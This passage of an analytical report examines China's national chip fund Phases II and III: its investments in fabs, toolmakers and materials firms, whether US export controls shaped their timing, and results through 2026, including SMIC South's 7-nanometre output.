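The three-point gain for equipment and materials is also uncertain. CITIC made its own estimate for Phase I but took the Phase II figures from another data provider. Different sources' estimates of Phase I's share range from 2.6% to 7%. The increase in money is more convincing because Phase II is a larger fund. Seven per cent of the 138.7 billion yuan usually cited as Phase I's total is 9.7 billion, while 10% of Phase II's registered capital would be 20.4 billion. The Phase II figure assumes the fund invests all its capital in the same proportions, and deals with known amounts account for well under half of that capital.

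Phase II's main investing period is probably over. CITIC says the first two funds each had five years to invest and five to recover their money, so Phase II's investing period would have ended in October 2024. The ZhongAn deal, reported in January 2025, came slightly later. National Silicon's report gives October 2029 as the end of Phase II's term.

Phase III has moved further toward suppliers, at least by number of deals. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet ijiwei, describes three investment areas: advanced packaging and reusable chip designs, equipment and materials, and AI chips. Equipment and materials have been the most active area. Phase III put 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which makes machines for bonding stacked memory chips, and DIGITIMES reported an investment in the materials company Nantong Crystal in November 2025. The AI investments include YunSilicon, which makes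 networking chips for computing clusters, and TsingMicro, which makes AI processors.

In December 2025, Phase III committed US$1.832 billion (nearly 13 billion yuan) to SMIC South, about 28 times its investment in Piotech Jianke. A count of Phase III's deals can therefore mislead in the same way as a count of Phase II's. The deal is consistent with TrendForce's article, which contrasts Phase III with the funding of mature fabs, because SMIC South makes advanced chips. CITIC had expected manufacturing to remain the largest part of Phase III.

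## Timing, results and the influence of US export controls

While Phase II was investing, the United States made it steadily harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. From the SMIC South deal onward, the press linked the fund to US controls, but the dates support that link much better for some deals than for others.

### US measures and the deals around them

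| Date | US measure | Phase II at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Export ban on ZTE | Fundraising under way |
| May 2019 | Entity Listing of Huawei | Registered that October |
| 15 May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | SMIC South, same day |
| December 2020 | Entity Listing of SMIC | SMIC's Beijing fab, same month; AMEC, July 2021; Lingang fab, November 2021 |
| October 2022 | Controls on chipmaking machines | Hua Hong's Wuxi fab, 2023; ChangXin Xinqiao, October 2023 |
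| December 2022 | Entity Listing of YMTC | YMTC, 2023 |
| December 2024 | More foreign direct product rules | Nanjing ZhongAn, reported January 2025 |
| September 2025 | Controls on affiliates of listed companies, now suspended | No new money for SMIC South, December 2025 |

In April 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, banned ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker, from obtaining US goods, software and technology in an order meant to last nearly seven years, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). The bureau ended the ban that July with its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

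Several later measures used the Entity List, a list of organisations to which US technology can be exported only with a licence. A listing could halt a chipmaker's production. Ito recounts that the United States listed Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker, in October 2018, and that its joint production with the Taiwanese foundry UMC stopped.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment and designs its own chips, to the Entity List through its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Foreign foundries could still make Huawei's chips on US machines. The bureau's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) closed much of that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. From 15 May 2020, foundries outside the United States needed a licence to supply Huawei-designed chips made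 on equipment derived from certain US technology, though chips already in production could ship until mid-September. The bureau revised the rule again in August in its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and ten related companies, including SMIC South, to its Entity List on 18 December 2020 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). Officials would normally refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and would decide other applications case by case.

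In October 2022 the United States shifted the focus of its export controls from individual Chinese companies to China's chip industry as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of specified chipmaking machines to China from 7 October. From 12 October it also restricted Americans from supporting the production of certain advanced chips there, including by providing services. Most licence applications faced a presumption of refusal, but fabs in China with American or some other foreign owners could get a case-by-case review.

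The Bureau of Industry and Security added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) cites a risk that YMTC would pass goods on to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. The rule set a presumption of denial for licences to supply YMTC with any item under US jurisdiction, a stricter policy than the one for SMIC. The bureau issued its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* in 2024.

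A September 2025 rule extended the export controls to affiliates of listed companies. It would probably cover SMIC's majority-owned fabs in Beijing and Lingang, which the 2020 listing did not name. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

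### How a control could redirect the fund

US export controls give the fund a reason to invest in Chinese toolmakers, because chipmakers that cannot buy foreign machines need domestic ones. Phase II bought its AMEC shares seven months after the US added SMIC to its Entity List, and agreed to back its first materials company that same month. This timing is consistent with the controls having influenced the fund, but its managers had promised to support makers of etching machines 15 months before SMIC was added to the list.

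The deals with known amounts don't show a larger response to the October 2022 controls, even though those controls were much broader. About 6.5 billion of the 8.2 billion yuan for equipment and materials came before October 2022, and the two later deals were both in materials. Some later equipment investments, including SMIF and Nanjing ZhongAn, have no published amount, so the true fall in investment may be smaller.

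US measures can also leave the state to replace a company's foreign investors, but SMIC probably wanted state funds more to share the risk of its new fabs. In November 2020, President Trump banned US investment in companies that the Pentagon considered "Communist Chinese military companies", and the Pentagon soon named SMIC as one, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020). Phase II had committed its money to SMIC South six months earlier. SMIC could also raise money elsewhere. It listed in Shanghai that July, about six weeks after applying, and it could borrow cheaply. By Ito's figures, it paid about 1.5% interest on its debt in 2020, when the average prime rate for five-year loans was 4.7%.

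YMTC is a better example, because Phase II invested in it in 2023, soon after the US added it to the Entity List. But YMTC had other reasons to need money. Its parent, Tsinghua Unigroup, had applied for a court-led bankruptcy reorganisation in July 2021, and the memory market was in a slump in 2023.

If controls make advanced fabs hard to equip, money may move to mature chips. Phase II's joint-venture fabs fit this pattern. SMIC South, an advanced fab, came first, and the four later ones all make mature chips. SMIC could still hope to get licences for most of the machines those four needed. In 2022, Ito expected China to keep investing heavily in mature processes, materials and equipment, because restrictions on advanced machines limited what it could build at 10 nanometres and below.

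But Chinese policy already favoured such fabs before SMIC's listing. In August 2020 the State Council offered ten years without corporate income tax to chip projects at 28 nanometres or below that would operate for at least 15 years. A 28-nanometre fab like SMIC's in Beijing could only just qualify. The same policy exempted qualifying companies from tariffs on raw materials, consumables and parts for chipmaking machines. This made foreign supplies cheaper, which suggests that replacing them was not the government's only aim.

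YMTC also fits this explanation badly. Licenses for its machines were harder to get than licenses for SMIC's, yet Phase II invested in it after the listing. Export controls might reduce investment in a fab because foreign machines are scarce, or increase it because the company needs rescuing. If both outcomes count as evidence for the explanation, the timing of the investments cannot show that the controls caused them.

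The last mechanism is growth in toolmakers' orders, which requires bigger factories and therefore more capital. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, reported that the leading toolmakers were expanding through acquisitions and fundraising. Chen attributed this to AI investment, new memory capacity and import substitution. Of these, only import substitution has much to do with export controls.

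Strong demand also attracts other investors to toolmakers, which then need Phase II less. The fund supplied only about 30% of the 8.2 billion yuan that AMEC apparently raised in 2021. According to Ito, chip and chip-equipment companies raised 139.8 billion yuan on China's domestic stock market in 2020, more than twice the 2019 figure. This may partly explain why so little of Phase II's money went to equipment, since the best toolmakers could raise money elsewhere, while few private investors would pay for a fab.

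Controls can hurt toolmakers too. The rule that listed YMTC also listed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines. The listing made it harder for the company to buy American parts it might need, just when Chinese fabs had more reason to want its machines.

### Plans that came before the controls

The second fund was already in preparation when the ZTE ban began. That month, a spokesperson for China's industry ministry said China was raising money for it because chipmaking needs a great deal of capital and technology, according to Shine's *China to establish second-phase national IC fund*. The ministry also invited overseas investors to take part, which suggests that the fund was not conceived as a defence against foreign sanctions. Officials did cite the ZTE case as a warning that China should invest heavily in chips, so the ban probably strengthened the argument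 for the fund.

The planned size of Phase II also hardly changed. Industry insiders predicted about 200 billion yuan in April 2018, and the fund registered with 204.15 billion in October 2019. Between those dates, the United States added Fujian Jinhua and Huawei to its Entity List. A larger total would have been the obvious sign that those listings had transformed Beijing's plans for the fund.

The SMIC South deal became public on the day the Huawei rule took effect. South China Morning Post's *China injects US$2.2 billion into local chip maker SMIC* and TechNode reported the two events together. But according to SMIC's circular, the talks had begun in March, so the investors were not reacting to the rule's announcement. They may have expected a similar rule, since Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year.

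An earlier agreement is stronger evidence against a direct link. On 30 January 2018, more than two months before the ZTE ban, SMIC, Phase I and Shanghai's first chip fund agreed to raise SMIC South's registered capital from US$210 million to US$3.5 billion. The 2020 deal repeated the arrangement, with the second national fund and the second Shanghai fund providing the new state money.

The Huawei rule may even have weakened the business case for SMIC South, though the investors still signed. TechNode cites an April 2020 Reuters report that Huawei was moving production of its chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to SMIC. The new rule also covered deliveries within China, so SMIC would need a licence to make Huawei's chips on equipment derived from the specified US technology.

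The fund may also have helped provoke some of the US controls that people use to explain its investments. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020) reported that a Commerce Department official described SMIC's listing as pre-emptive. The official said SMIC still made mostly older chips but would "certainly" need a US tool to reach 10 nanometres and below. Phase II had just helped pay for a fab that was supposed to go beyond 14 nanometres. Ito also lists China's large state support for its chip industry among the reasons for US measures.

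### The 2023 slump and local projects

Phase II's largest known deal, for ChangXin Xinqiao, came a year after the October 2022 controls, which cover the production of certain DRAM chips. It also came in a year of heavy losses for CXMT. The fund may have stepped in because the company had trouble buying machines, because private investors were wary of a loss-making memory maker, or for both reasons.

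Phase II's investing period was probably due to end in 2024, which gave it a reason apart from US export controls to invest large sums in 2023. Its investment that year in Hua Hong's Wuxi fab also suggests that it was not only responding to the controls, since the fab makes mature chips and the October 2022 rule was aimed at advanced ones.

Local governments' chip plans had already caused trouble by then. Ito cites an estimate that by June 2019 they had set up or planned chip funds with a combined target of more than 700 billion yuan, over three times Phase II's capital. Several local projects collapsed, including Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. In October 2020 China's planning agency criticised localities for blindly launching projects with companies that lacked experience, technology and talent. It wanted to concentrate chip projects in fewer companies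 and regions.

Phase II's largest later fab deals fit that policy. They went to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which already knew how to run fabs, and local state investors usually invested alongside Phase II. Local governments still got their factories, but established chipmakers ran them. Beijing had good reasons to prefer this arrangement even without US pressure, because it had just lost money on inexperienced companies.

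The evidence for US influence is strongest for the fund's choice of mature-node fabs after SMIC was added to the US Entity List, and less clear for its rescue of YMTC. It is weak for the fund's creation and size and for the SMIC South deal. Most of the known money for equipment and materials, where the usual account implies the strongest effect, came before the broadest controls.

### Results by 2026

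Fabs that make mature chips are busy. SMIC's revenue reached US$3.006 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 36.1% from a year earlier, and its net profit rose 261.7% to US$479 million, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). SMIC used about 94% of its capacity and Hua Hong nearly 103%. Both companies credited demand from AI. Besides processors, AI data centres need many power-management and interface chips, most of which fabs can make at 28 nanometres and above.

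This is good news for an investor in mature fabs, though nobody would have predicted it from the September 2019 speech. SMIC's co-chief executive also mentioned returning overseas orders and more local manufacturing in China. US controls probably contributed to the increase in local manufacturing, but the AI boom would have filled many of the same production lines even without the controls.

China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, largely because of CXMT, according to *Semiconductors*, an industry profile by the German research institute MERICS. Chinese toolmakers have also climbed the world rankings, but Phase II's contribution is hard to isolate because Phase I had already invested in Naura and AMEC, and both received other state help.

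Besides money from the national funds, chip companies received subsidies and tax breaks, according to Ito's paper. Government subsidies to listed chip companies rose from 2.65 billion yuan in 2015 to 11.65 billion in 2020, when SMIC alone received 2.49 billion. AMEC received 253 million yuan in subsidies and paid income tax at an effective rate of 4%, against a statutory 25%. By another estimate in the paper, building an advanced logic fab in China and running it for ten years cost 63% of the US figure, and state support, which includes far more than the national funds, explained 70% of the difference.

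A before-and-after comparison of AMEC's sales or patents around July 2021 would not separate Phase II's effects from those of subsidies, tax breaks and Phase I's older stake. Comparing AMEC with toolmakers that Phase II did not fund could also mislead, because the fund promised to support leading firms, which may grow faster with or without it.

### SMIC South and the supply of AI chips

SMIC South was making 14-nanometre chips when Phase II invested. It now runs SMIC's 7-nanometre process, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). MERICS reports that SMIC has produced a 7-nanometre phone chip and a line of AI chips for Huawei. Phase II therefore part-owns one of the most important factories for China's own AI chips. MERICS estimates that SMIC is about five years behind TSMC, which introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018.

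SMIC reached 7 nanometres without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. A fab can do this with older deep ultraviolet machines by patterning the same layer several times, but this takes more machine time per wafer. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) describes tight limits on equipment at 14 nanometres and below, with supply lagging behind demand.

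The timing of Phase II's investment in SMIC South may have mattered more than the amount. The 2020 investors had to pay in full by the end of that year, and SMIC South expected to use about US$2 billion in 2020. It could therefore order foreign machines well before the October 2022 controls, and some before the US added it to the Entity List. Chinese toolmakers could not have supplied a complete set. Phase II may well have done more for China's supply of AI chips by helping SMIC South buy foreign machines in time than through all its investments in domestic equipment.

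New US rules have made that supply more valuable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also makes foreign foundries harder to use for chip designers without US approval. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a foundry must presume an advanced logic chip from such a designer is a restricted AI chip, and that the rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise.

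Chinese companies that lose access to foreign chips or foundries will probably want more chips from SMIC South, but the fab cannot expand quickly with money alone while machines are scarce. In 2025 SMIC began testing a deep ultraviolet lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. If the machine works, SMIC could depend less on foreign suppliers for the equipment it finds hardest to replace, although MERICS cautions that volume production can come years after testing.
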